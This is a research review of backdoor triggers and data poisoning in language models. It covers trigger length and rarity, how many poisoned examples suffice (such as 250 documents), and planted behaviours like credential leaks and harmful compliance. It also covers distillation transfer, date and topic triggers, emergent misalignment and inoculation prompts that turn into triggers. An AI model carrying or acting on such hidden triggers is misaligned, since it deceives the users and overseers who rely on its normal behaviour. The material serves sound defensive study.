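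The researchers attribute this to how models represent position. Rotary encodings change smoothly from one position to the next, so the model represents inputs of 63 and 64 tokens almost identically. But two different words can have very different embeddings.

A further experiment showed that a model trained to activate at 90 tokens or more had learned something closer to "some tokens are far apart" than to a count of tokens. The researchers gave it inputs of 30 to 60 tokens and changed the position numbers attached to the tokens. Adding 40 or 80 to every number had no effect, and the model gave the target answer 24.2% of the time, about as often as that answer was correct. Doubling the numbers, which also doubles the distances between tokens, raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Padding that the model was set to ignore made no difference. The proof by Kawata and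 colleagues does not rule out this kind of distance-based positional rule.

The smooth encoding probably also explains why contrast examples near the target length sharpened the boundary but also lowered peak activation. If the model can barely distinguish 63 tokens from 64, training it to behave normally at 63 also weakens the response at 64. Yang and colleagues did not face this trade-off with word triggers, perhaps because a missing word is much easier to detect than an input that is one token too short.

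A trigger based on an exact length is also easier to disrupt than one based on a minimum length. The researchers added normal examples that met the length condition, which a real dataset might contain by chance. With 100 of these examples, activation fell to 78% for an exact length, 87% for a range and 95% for a minimum length. A minimum length covers many more inputs, so a few contradictory examples affect a smaller share of them.

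The researchers also trained a model to respond to the meaningless token "cf" only in inputs of at least a minimum length. The training data included 300 contrast examples, which paired "cf" in a shorter input with a normal response. The model still began to respond to "cf" below the minimum length, because most of these examples were too far below it to show where the boundary was. It learned to require both conditions only when the researchers included more contrast examples just short of the boundary.

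### Length, rarity and contrast examples

For triggers made of words, it helps to split the false activation rate into two factors:

> false activation rate = Σ P(s) × g(s)

Here s is any incomplete set of the trigger's words, including none of them. P(s) is the share of ordinary prompts that contain exactly that set, and g(s) is the probability that the model activates on such a prompt. Choosing rarer words lowers P for the sets that contain them, and contrast examples lower g. Adding a word makes ordinary text less likely to contain the full trigger, but it does not directly change how the model responds to the shorter fragments, which are usually much more common.

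In Yang and colleagues' film-review model, g was about 93% for the weekend fragment. If 1% of negative reviews contained that fragment, the model would mislabel nearly 1% of all negative reviews because of it. Adding another clause to the trigger would not fix this unless training also taught the model to require the new clause.

A single rare word can be enough to keep P low. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the word "dormant", chosen partly because it is uncommon in three large collections of chatbot conversations. By comparison, "the" appears in more than 93% of the conversations in each collection. But a word's rarity is a poor guide to P if the model also responds to its synonyms. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) used "briefly" to make models give long answers, and found that "succinctly", "compactly" and "shortly" had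 the same effect. P then depends on how often any of these words appears, and the paper concludes that users could easily set off the backdoor by accident.

Rarity does not seem to make a trigger more effective. Shen and colleagues planted nine trigger words that differed widely in how often they appeared in the fine-tuning data. "The", which appeared about 40,000 times, needed 1.72 copies on average to change the answer, while "useful", which appeared 128 times, needed 3.46. The model could still classify ordinary reviews because it had apparently learned to respond only to an unusual number of uses of "the", and a few were not enough to set off the backdoor. Even a very common word can therefore be part of a selective trigger.

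Yang and colleagues came closest to testing length alone in a second experiment, which kept their contrast method and added a fourth word to each trigger. The average activation rate on fragments across all five datasets was 7.4% with three words and 7.8% with four. It fell only on Yelp. On film reviews, contrast training with three words had already brought the rate close to background, so a fourth word could improve it little. Extra words probably help more without contrast examples, but in the tool-use study, which had none, the gain was also small after the second word. Length limits how selective a trigger can be, and the training examples largely determine how close the model gets to that limit.

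## Tests of how often the trigger appears in training

Whether a model learns a backdoor depends on how many examples it sees as well as on what they contain. When a paper calls a trigger frequent or rare in training, it may mean any of three quantities:

- the number of poisoned examples;
- their share of the training data;
- how often the trigger's tokens appear in clean text.

If 100 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, the count is 100 and the share is 1%. Adding 90,000 clean examples leaves the count unchanged but cuts the share to 0.1%. Token frequency depends on the trigger's wording, because a made-up word may never appear in the clean examples, while a word like "given" may appear in thousands.

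### The same 250 documents in models of different sizes

Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Under that assumption, an attacker needs more poisoned text for a larger model, because larger models train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. Each contained an ordinary passage, a trigger word and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

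They measured the effect by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size. With 100, the backdoor failed in all of them. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, which gives these shares:

> 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens
>
> 13 billion weights: 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% of the training tokens
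>
> 600 million weights: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% of the training tokens

The share was about 22 times smaller in the largest model than in the smallest, yet the backdoor still worked. The smallest model had the highest share but the weakest backdoor. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the others, according to a chart from Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study.

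Model size and the amount of data grew together in this comparison, so larger models might have offset the dilution by learning more from each poisoned document. To separate the two factors, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents each time. This is better evidence that the amount of clean data matters little, although it covers only a fourfold range.

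They found the same pattern when they resumed pretraining Pythia-6.9B, an open model, to plant a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. The activation rate again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even as their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. Four fully poisoned batches were enough to plant the backdoor, with no clear difference between models that had already trained on 35,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text.

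### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful questions unless a trigger followed them. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples still largely determined the activation rate. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples:

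> activation rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86ᵏ)

According to this formula, an activation rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Other formulas could fit the same results, so extrapolating from this one to much larger datasets is unsafe. GPT-3.5-turbo, trained to switch to German, passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes.

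The Llama models also stayed selective. One of them, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful questions that carried the trigger and refused all harmful questions without one. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%.

In Pythia, near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat during poisoning. When pretraining continued on clean text, this accuracy recovered quickly, while the activation rate declined much more slowly. Clean training can therefore make a backdoor more selective well before removing it.

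In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues added one contrast example, a harmful question with a refusal, for every poisoned example. When they enlarged the dataset, they added only harmless instructions. The results show that this unrelated data made little difference, but they don't show what would happen if the number of contrast examples grew.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the number of contrast examples separately from the number of poisoned examples. They trained 161 versions of Qwen3-4B to operate software tools and to leak the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. The contrast examples were clean conversations with earlier dates. No model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an activation rate of 90%, even when nearly half of its training data was poisoned. Models commonly reached that rate with about 1,000 or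 more poisoned examples.

In this experiment, the balance between poisoned and clean examples largely determined whether the behaviour stayed tied to the trigger, whereas the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the behaviour at all. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 working backdoors activated on at most 2% of ordinary prompts. When they did outnumber them, only 7 of 27 were that selective.

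*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a threshold of around 50 poisoned examples for compliance with harmful requests in models with one to eight billion parameters.

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples needed | Range of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, Souly and colleagues | between 100 and 250 documents | 6 billion to 260 billion tokens |
| Switch to German in GPT-3.5, Souly and colleagues | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
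| Harmful compliance, *The 'Sure' Trap* | about 50 | 1,000 to 10,000 examples |
| Credential leak, Pallakonda and colleagues | 750 to 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 clean examples |

The studies define success differently, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Lelle's citation trigger became reliable with about 25 examples. The number of examples needed seems to depend much more on the behaviour and the training method than on the size of the dataset. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoning up to 0.01% of the pretraining data produced an activation rate of at most 1.4% after later training, so the figure of 250 documents does not apply to every behaviour.

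### Density, order and learning rate

The effect of a fixed number of poisoned examples depends on how they are distributed across batches. In the Pythia experiments, each batch contained 1,024 examples, and the model updated its weights once per batch. When poisoned examples made up a larger share of a batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that it needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. 1,024 poisoned examples affect two updates if they make up 50% of each batch they appear in, and about ten if they make up 10%.

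The order of the examples had a larger effect in the Llama experiments. Spreading the poisoned examples evenly through the data worked best. When they all came at the beginning, the clean examples that followed removed most of the effect. Twenty poisoned examples could establish the backdoor at the beginning but not at the end, where 100 were enough. Souly and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect that the earlier clean training made the behaviour harder to learn.

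The number needed also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. For GPT-3.5 with 1,000 training examples, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number needed for 80% activation from 20 to 90. This change is much larger than the one the Llama formula gives for a hundredfold increase in data.

### Why the count could matter more than the share

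One hypothesis is that clean examples without the trigger do little to weaken the association. Consider a simple model that adds up weighted features of the input. After each example, training changes the trigger's weight by:

> learning rate × error × x

Here x is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. Clean examples with x = 0 do not change this weight, however many there are. In a batch of B examples, each poisoned example's contribution to the update is scaled by 1/B, whatever the size of the dataset. The initial push towards the backdoor over one pass through the data is therefore proportional to the number of poisoned examples times the learning rate, divided by B.

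Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, provide some mathematical support. They proved that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier if its strength r, the length of its feature vector, satisfies:

> r > ½ × (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

Here n is the size of the training set, R is the greatest length of a clean example, C sets how heavily training penalises errors, and τ is an upper bound on how much the clean examples overlap with the direction of the poisoned one. If there is no overlap, τ is zero and the condition reduces to r > 1/√C, which does not depend on n. For any fixed nonzero overlap, the strength that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to n once the dataset is large.

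In this model, clean data makes the backdoor harder to plant only if the data shares features with the trigger. But a numerical feature can be made arbitrarily strong, unlike a word in a document. A language model also uses the same weights for many purposes, so clean text can disturb an association without containing the trigger. This would explain why the Pythia backdoor faded during clean pretraining. The hypothesis therefore predicts that unrelated clean data has a small but nonzero effect.

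It would count against the hypothesis if the required number of poisoned examples rose in proportion to the amount of unrelated clean data, or if normal examples containing the trigger weakened the backdoor no more than normal examples without it. *MetaBackdoor* fits the hypothesis on the second point, since 100 normal examples that met its length condition reduced activation.

If clean, trigger-free data strengthened a backdoor while the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, that would be harder for the hypothesis to explain.

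### Clean data that brings out a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue number sequences for prompts that contained the name "Michael". The resulting lists contained no German, but a model's outputs can carry traces of its other tendencies, and a copy of the same model can pick up those traces in training. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German.

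They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or no name. The new model answered in German on 72% of conversational prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Extra training steps do not explain the change, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps still gave 0%. Using 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones gave at most 4%. The smaller Gemma-3-4b-it went from 0% to 98.7% in a similar test.

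The effect also appeared when the training answers came from existing datasets:

| Model and behaviour | Poisoned data only | With clean data | With clean data, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digit classifier, wrongly answers "7" | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

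For the persona, the poisoned data consisted of 600 requests from "Michael", answered with bird names that are no longer in use. In the 20,000 clean examples, other users got current bird names. The model then answered unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century, but mostly when Michael asked them. An automated judge scored the answers. In a manual check of 220 Gemma answers that the judge had counted as showing the persona, only 55.5% showed a coherent one, so the rate of 71.9% for Qwen may also be too high.

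In the misalignment test, the poisoned examples were answers that exploit a scoring rule instead of doing the task well. They came with an inoculation prompt stating that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. Replacing all but 194 of the 970 poisoned examples with clean ones raised the misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%. Under a similar prompt that the model had not seen in training, the rate was 9.5%, compared with 5.0% before training, so part of the effect extended to a near-trigger.

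The digit experiment shows the effect of the clean data most clearly. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". They also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network then classified 83.5% of new images of 0 to 4 as "7" even without the patch. It had mainly linked "7" to those digits, so the patch had little effect on other digits.

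Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 broke that link and left the patch as the feature that predicted "7". The patch then worked on 60.5% of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it in training. Adding more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead had no such effect.

Clarke and colleagues describe this process with a regression model that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger. With only poisoned data, the two features always appear together. Training then favours the task feature, because it is stronger and needs a smaller change in its weight. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone does not produce the behaviour. The fraction of the behaviour that the model attributes to the trigger is:

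> L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poisoned task. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists changing the weights for the task and the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with matching clean data, the formula gives:

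| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | L | German answers to "Michael", Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 | at most 4% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0.21 | 0% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 | 72% |

L is not a response rate, so only the general pattern is comparable. The formula also suggests how this result could fit with Souly and colleagues' findings. As the amount of matching clean data grows, L approaches 1/(1 + c/nₚ), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues always had plenty of clean data, and their Llama experiment included one contrast example for every poisoned one, so they may have been in the range where more clean data no longer helps. Neither study tested this connection directly.

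The kind of clean data matters, as q implies. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the model never answered in German. In the misalignment test, general instructions still raised the misalignment rate to 9.7%, compared with 15.7% for matching tasks.

The regression model does not account for some results. Gemma learned the German backdoor from poisoned data alone once it had about 50,000 examples. Too much clean data could also weaken the effect. With 500 poisoned lists, increasing the clean lists from 25,000 to 200,000 reduced the highest rate from 10% to 0% in one run and from 24% to 2% in another. By then, there was only about one poisoned example for every three batches. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the backdoor persisted even with 400,000 clean lists.

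This limit is probably not general. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on about one poisoned document per billion tokens, so nearly all of its batches contained none. Gibberish after a trigger is a much stronger signal than a faint pattern in number lists, so a model may learn it from less frequent examples.

Training a model on suspicious data alone can therefore make the data look harmless. A test would also need to include the clean data that will accompany the suspicious data in training.

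### Common and rare words in distillation

Token frequency matters differently in distillation, where a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next token. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested whether a teacher's backdoor passes to a student that trains only on ordinary instructions.

The first experiments used six existing backdoors that made Llama 2 comply with harmful requests. Their trigger tokens appeared in only about 1% of the instructions in Alpaca, the dataset used for distillation, and activation rates in the students stayed below 6%. Weak backdoors in the teacher cannot fully explain the low rates in the students, because one single-word trigger worked 93.3% of the time in the teacher and 2.0% in the student.

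De Muri and colleagues then built a trigger from three words that are each common in Alpaca but rarely appear together. In the same Llama 2 setting, the student complied with 25.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 5.1% without it. When the target behaviour was answering in French, the student did so 62.8% of the time with the trigger and 1.9% without it.

This is probably because each of the three trigger words, on its own, makes the teacher slightly more likely to produce the target behaviour, though not enough to change its answer. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities can learn this shift over thousands of examples, even though the teacher's written answers look normal. When all three words appear together, the learned shifts add up. If a rare word never appears in the student's data, the student gets no information about how the teacher responds to it.

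De Muri and colleagues varied the share of Alpaca examples that contained at least one of the trigger words. The backdoor transferred more strongly as that share rose, and most of the effect came from examples with exactly one of the words. The teacher's training probably contributed. They had removed every clean instruction that contained a trigger word, so its training data had no examples to teach it to ignore the words individually. Adding such examples should weaken the transfer, but they did not test this.

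Factors other than frequency also matter. Single-word triggers transferred poorly in this setting too, and no method of choosing words worked best on every dataset. Common words help because the student trains repeatedly on the teacher's response to them. In ordinary poisoning, the same words could hinder the backdoor because they also appear in clean examples with normal answers.

### Trigger frequency and length together

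None of these experiments varied the trigger's length and its token frequency independently while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. The closest is *Rapid Poison* (2026), where rare triggers still worked on a safety classifier and longer ones worked better.

A fuller test would compare triggers of one, three and five words, made from either common or rare words, and vary the number of poisoned examples. It would also run each comparison with and without contrast examples, because ordinary text already provides some contrast for a long trigger made of common words but almost none for one made of rare words. Otherwise, an apparent effect of trigger length could come from the clean data.

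The tests would also have to include near-triggers. Clarke and colleagues checked that other names did not produce German answers, but they did not try names that resemble "Michael". Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy, but they did not vary the length of the trigger or how common its words were. It is therefore unclear whether a model needs more poisoned examples to learn to respond to a longer trigger only when all of its words are present.

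## Tests with topics, dates and phrasings as triggers

A backdoor's trigger can be the meaning of a prompt as well as a string of tokens. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes attacks that rely on surface patterns, such as a particular word, from attacks that rely on a topic. In one topic-based attack, the attacker trains a model to answer every prompt about a chosen political figure with negative sentiment.

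A model trained to respond to a topic may instead learn to respond to a particular word. For example, prompts about a politician usually contain the politician's name, so a rule based on the name alone would fit the training data. Paraphrases and negated versions of the trigger help to tell these rules apart. If the model relies on meaning, a paraphrase should still trigger the behaviour even though the words have changed. A negated version reverses the meaning but keeps most of the words, so it should trigger the behaviour if the model relies on wording. Much of the evidence comes from unintended triggers, which researchers found by testing models that had seemed safe.

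### Poisonous fish recipes

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful output, such as code with security holes, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues discovered this "emergent misalignment" in 2025. Their fine-tuned models praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models in which this behaviour appears only when the prompt shares features with the harmful training data. They generated recipes for 3,000 fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and harmless recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They tested the models on eight questions that did not ask for recipes, each in a generic and a sea-themed version. The table gives three of these questions for GPT-4o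 trained on the 20% mixture.

| Subject of the question | Misaligned answers, generic version | Sea-themed version | Misaligned answers, sea-themed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck | 0% | In the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | For a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |
| Being bored on a road trip | 0% | On a fishing trip | 8.7% |

The fishing question shares a word with the recipes, so a rule based on "fish" could explain the highest rate. That rule can't explain the result on the maritime question, which suggests the model had learned something about the topic. The sea-themed questions also give more detail than the generic ones, so a stricter control would move the questions to another specific setting, such as mining.

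The harmless recipes were contrast examples with the same form as the poisonous ones, so a model that linked harm to recipes in general would have made errors in training. As in Clarke and colleagues' experiments on dilution, the clean data made a narrower cue the best predictor. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not fall, so that test did not reveal the problem either.

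### Formats and stated purposes

When the clean data looks nothing like the harmful data, many more features separate the two. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them on general questions. In half of the tests, a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

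With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time in this format, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. At 90% insecure code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Without the coding prompt, they stayed below 0.4% and 2.1% for every mixture up to 90%. Some individual prompts gave odd results that don't show in the averages. When the researchers offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, for example, the misalignment rate could fall as the share of insecure code rose, and this held across six training runs.

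The coding prompt shared several features with the training data, including its template and its references to code. The test therefore can't show whether the models responded to the subject of programming, the layout or a particular phrase.

Training on harmless data afterwards weakened the association. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Its misalignment rate fell close to zero without the coding prompt and to 0.41% with it. That 0.41% is only about ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions in each of three training runs), mostly to two of the questions. Dubiński and colleagues cite a much larger effect in 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Safety training had removed misalignment on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of the earlier effect remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent,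 so the misalignment now depended on the kind of task.

A stated purpose can also become a trigger. In one of the original datasets on emergent misalignment, users ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on it had seemed aligned, presumably because the request explained the bad code. Dubiński and colleagues put general questions in a similar message about preparing class materials. GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, compared with almost never when trained on secure code. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the same framing.

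The training requests varied in wording, which makes it more plausible that the model responded to their shared purpose. But the test message contained the sentence "This is for legitimate purposes only", which appears in the training data. The same response to a paraphrase without that sentence would be better evidence that the model had learned the purpose.

### Triggers that the training data does not contain

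A fishing trip is close to the subject of the recipes, but a model can also respond to a trigger it has to work out from a pattern. Betley and colleagues (2025) called this an inductive backdoor in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*.

Suppose a trainer fine-tunes a model to answer in Italian when a prompt mentions Rome, in Greek when it mentions Athens, in Polish when it mentions Warsaw, and in English when it mentions no capital city. The model could fit this data by learning three separate links between a city and a language, or by learning one rule: answer in the main language of the country whose capital the prompt mentions. Both work perfectly on the training data and differ only on other capitals. A model that learned the rule would answer in Portuguese when a prompt mentions Lisbon, even though neither Lisbon nor Portuguese appears in the fine-tuning data. It can do this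 because it learned in pretraining which country Lisbon belongs to.

A search of the fine-tuning data for Lisbon would find nothing to remove. Adding contrast examples, in this case a few English answers to prompts about other capitals, could still help because the general rule would get them wrong. But the person adding them would have to guess the rule first.

The target behaviour can also be missing from the training data. One dataset from the 2025 paper contains 90 personal questions with individually harmless answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions include an instruction to put the answer between start and end markers, which the dataset's 3,000 ordinary examples lack. Dubiński and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 trained on this data normally called itself ChatGPT. With the formatting instruction, it gave its name as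 Hitler 31% of the time and answered 11% of general questions in a misaligned way.

Here the trigger appeared in training, but the model had to infer the identity that connected the answers. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 biographical facts in the prompt before a question and found that models could also adopt the persona from these facts alone.

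### Dates

A backdoor meant to activate on a future date has to work on days that its training examples may not cover. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) lists several designs with time-based triggers. The Sleeper Agents experiments used the year stated in the prompt as the trigger, and a later attack made a tool-using model behave normally until a specified time.

A stated year is a string, so a model can respond to it without understanding time. In the Sleeper Agents recipe, the last digit of the year is enough to separate the two kinds of prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues' copies of that backdoor often activated with no year at all. For a condition that covers a range of dates, such as Pallakonda and colleagues' system date of 2026 or later, the informative tests are later years and dates in an unfamiliar format, since a model that had learned only the characters "2026" would fail on them.

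In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) used news of events after the model's training data ended as the trigger. The prompt didn't state the date, and no particular word marked the trigger. Models could largely tell past headlines from future ones, which made the trigger workable, but ordinary safety training removed the behaviour more easily than it removed backdoors with simple trigger phrases. This may be because future headlines have little in common except that the model hasn't seen them, whereas a trigger phrase stays the same.

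### Inoculation prompts as triggers

Developers sometimes make bad behaviour conditional on purpose, to keep it out of normal use. During training, they add an inoculation prompt that requests or excuses the behaviour, which makes the model less likely to adopt it in general. They then leave the prompt out in normal use. If the method works by tying the behaviour to the prompt, the prompt should become a trigger.

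Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved well with no system prompt, but misalignment returned under several harmless ones, including an instruction to be truth-seeking. A prompt that encouraged the model to be politically incorrect produced the highest rates of misalignment. None of these prompts had this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code. Several of the prompts share the training prompt's form, since they also tell the model what kind of assistant it is, although the researchers describe them as not resembling it.

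They then applied the method to the Hitler dataset, using the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". It suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs. All the tests kept the formatting instruction, so the model now had two conditions to check:

- With no system prompt, seven of the ten models called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time.
- With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%, well above the 31% for models that had never been inoculated.
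- With "When roleplaying, be funny!", it ranged from 0% in some models to 90% in others.
- With "Never adopt any unexpected characters", it was substantial, although this prompt forbids what the original requested.

A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person from the 20th century might, led the persona to return under a much narrower range of prompts, all very close to the original. The developer's choice of wording can therefore affect how many other prompts become triggers.

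Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, sorted these unexpected triggers by what they share with the training prompt or data. For a model inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, the four kinds look like this:

| Kind of test prompt | Example | What it shares with training |
|---|---|---|
| Negated | "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." | Nearly all the words |
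| Same structure | "You are a surprising, mysterious assistant." | The sentence pattern |
| Same keyword | A remark that good and evil are hard to define | One word |
| Same domain | A job at an adventure sports shop | The subject of the training data |

All four kinds brought back misaligned behaviour after inoculation prompting. The baseline was a prompt that gave the model the role of an astronomer, so assigning a role was not enough by itself. The researchers had chosen three training set-ups in which inoculation was known to leave such triggers, so their results show how varied the triggers can be, but not how often inoculation produces them.

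A third experiment by Dubiński and colleagues makes it less likely that plain obedience explains some of the response to an "evil" prompt. The training data consisted of wrong answers to trivia questions, and the inoculation prompt told the model to answer trivia questions wrongly and everything else truthfully and helpfully. GPT-4.1 trained on answers written by Qwen3-32B later gave misaligned replies to 21.6% of general questions under this prompt. The prompt therefore triggered misaligned behaviour on questions where it instructed the model to be truthful and helpful.

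The rate fell to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 was trained on answers it had written itself under the prompt (on-policy data). In that case, a harmless variant of the prompt and a variant with the opposite meaning had no effect. Training on such data requires a smaller change to the model, because the prompt already produces most of the answers. Training on its own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but not Qwen3-32B.

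Including reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer, also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers under its inoculation prompt 18.4% of the time after ordinary training on another model's answers, and 3.1% when the data included that model's reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning explains the wrong answers away, much as a longer inoculation prompt would. But the rate was still only 6.3% when they deleted the reasoning and left the empty tags around it. Most of the drop from 18.4% therefore occurred without any reasoning text, perhaps because of the changed format or differences in how the other model wrote its answers.

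### A token made to mark the boundary

Models have already learned meanings for words such as "evil" and "roleplaying", which may be why related prompts activate the same behaviour. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this by using a new token with no previous meaning. They further trained a base model with 120 billion weights on about 300 million tokens of documents about a "quarantine" mode, named only by the new token. According to the documents, AI systems may misbehave in this mode for research purposes and behave normally outside it.

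The researchers then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with system prompts that placed it in the special mode. When tested without the token, it gave misaligned answers to 21% of new advice questions and in 17% of broader tests. A model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents did so 49% and 41% of the time. The distinctive label in the prompt was therefore not enough to produce the lower rates, and the model also had to learn something about what the label meant.

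The boundary still leaked. The researchers changed the neutral system prompt "You are an AI assistant" by adding that the assistant was in a particular mode, which they named with an ordinary English word:

| Mode named in the system prompt | Misaligned, advice questions | Misaligned, broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

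On the advice questions, the word "quarantine" eliminated the method's entire benefit. Before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, all four prompts had given rates of 0% and 2%, so the words themselves were not harmful. O'Brien and colleagues describe the cues as similar in meaning to the training prompts. The phrase "in … mode" also resembles those prompts and could account for part of the rise. Testing a prompt that names an irrelevant mode, such as "holiday mode", would show how much.

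O'Brien and colleagues tested negation on models that had learned to give dangerous advice through reinforcement learning, in which a judge rewards the model's own answers. The test prompt told the model that it was not in the special mode. Across three training runs, one model was misaligned on both advice and general questions, one kept giving dangerous advice but improved on general questions, and one improved on both. None behaved as though it had understood the negation. The researchers conclude that the boundary depends more on the token's presence than on its meaning in context.

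The results with synonyms complicate this conclusion. The researchers asked the models what the token meant and tried the three most common answers in its place. Only "quarantine" worked about as well as the token. The models also described their own state as "quarantined", although they could not produce the token itself. The token had evidently acquired a meaning that the models could put into words, but they failed to combine that meaning with "not".

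In some runs, instructions about the form of the answer, such as avoiding exclamation marks, became another, unintended trigger. Every training prompt in those runs combined such instructions with a request for advice, and adding new instructions of this kind to the test questions then raised misalignment even without the token. Ordinary inoculation prompting was much less affected, and it matched or outperformed the new method in most other comparisons. The new method also did not work reliably on other models in the same family. It had little effect at 30 billion weights and mixed results at 550 billion.

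The documents reduced misalignment even when they did not describe unsafe behaviour. Documents describing a mode in which the model relates everything to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, or a mode that changes nothing, lowered it by an average of 9 percentage points on advice questions and 13 on the broader tests. Documents about unsafe behaviour lowered it by about 32 and 20 points. A familiar special context seems to help the model keep behaviours separate, and seems to help more when the documents' description of that context matches the unsafe behaviour.

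### Training the model to ignore the prompt

If the developer knows the trigger, one remedy is to train the model to behave as if the trigger were absent. Gautam and colleagues tested this with consistency training, which rewards a model for responding the same way to two versions of a prompt. They started from models that had been trained on harmful advice with an inoculation prompt. Each model wrote 200 answers without that prompt. One version of the method used all of these answers, and another dropped those that a judge would have counted as misaligned, which left about 126. The researchers then put the inoculation prompt before the same questions and fine-tuned each model on the answers it had given without the prompt.

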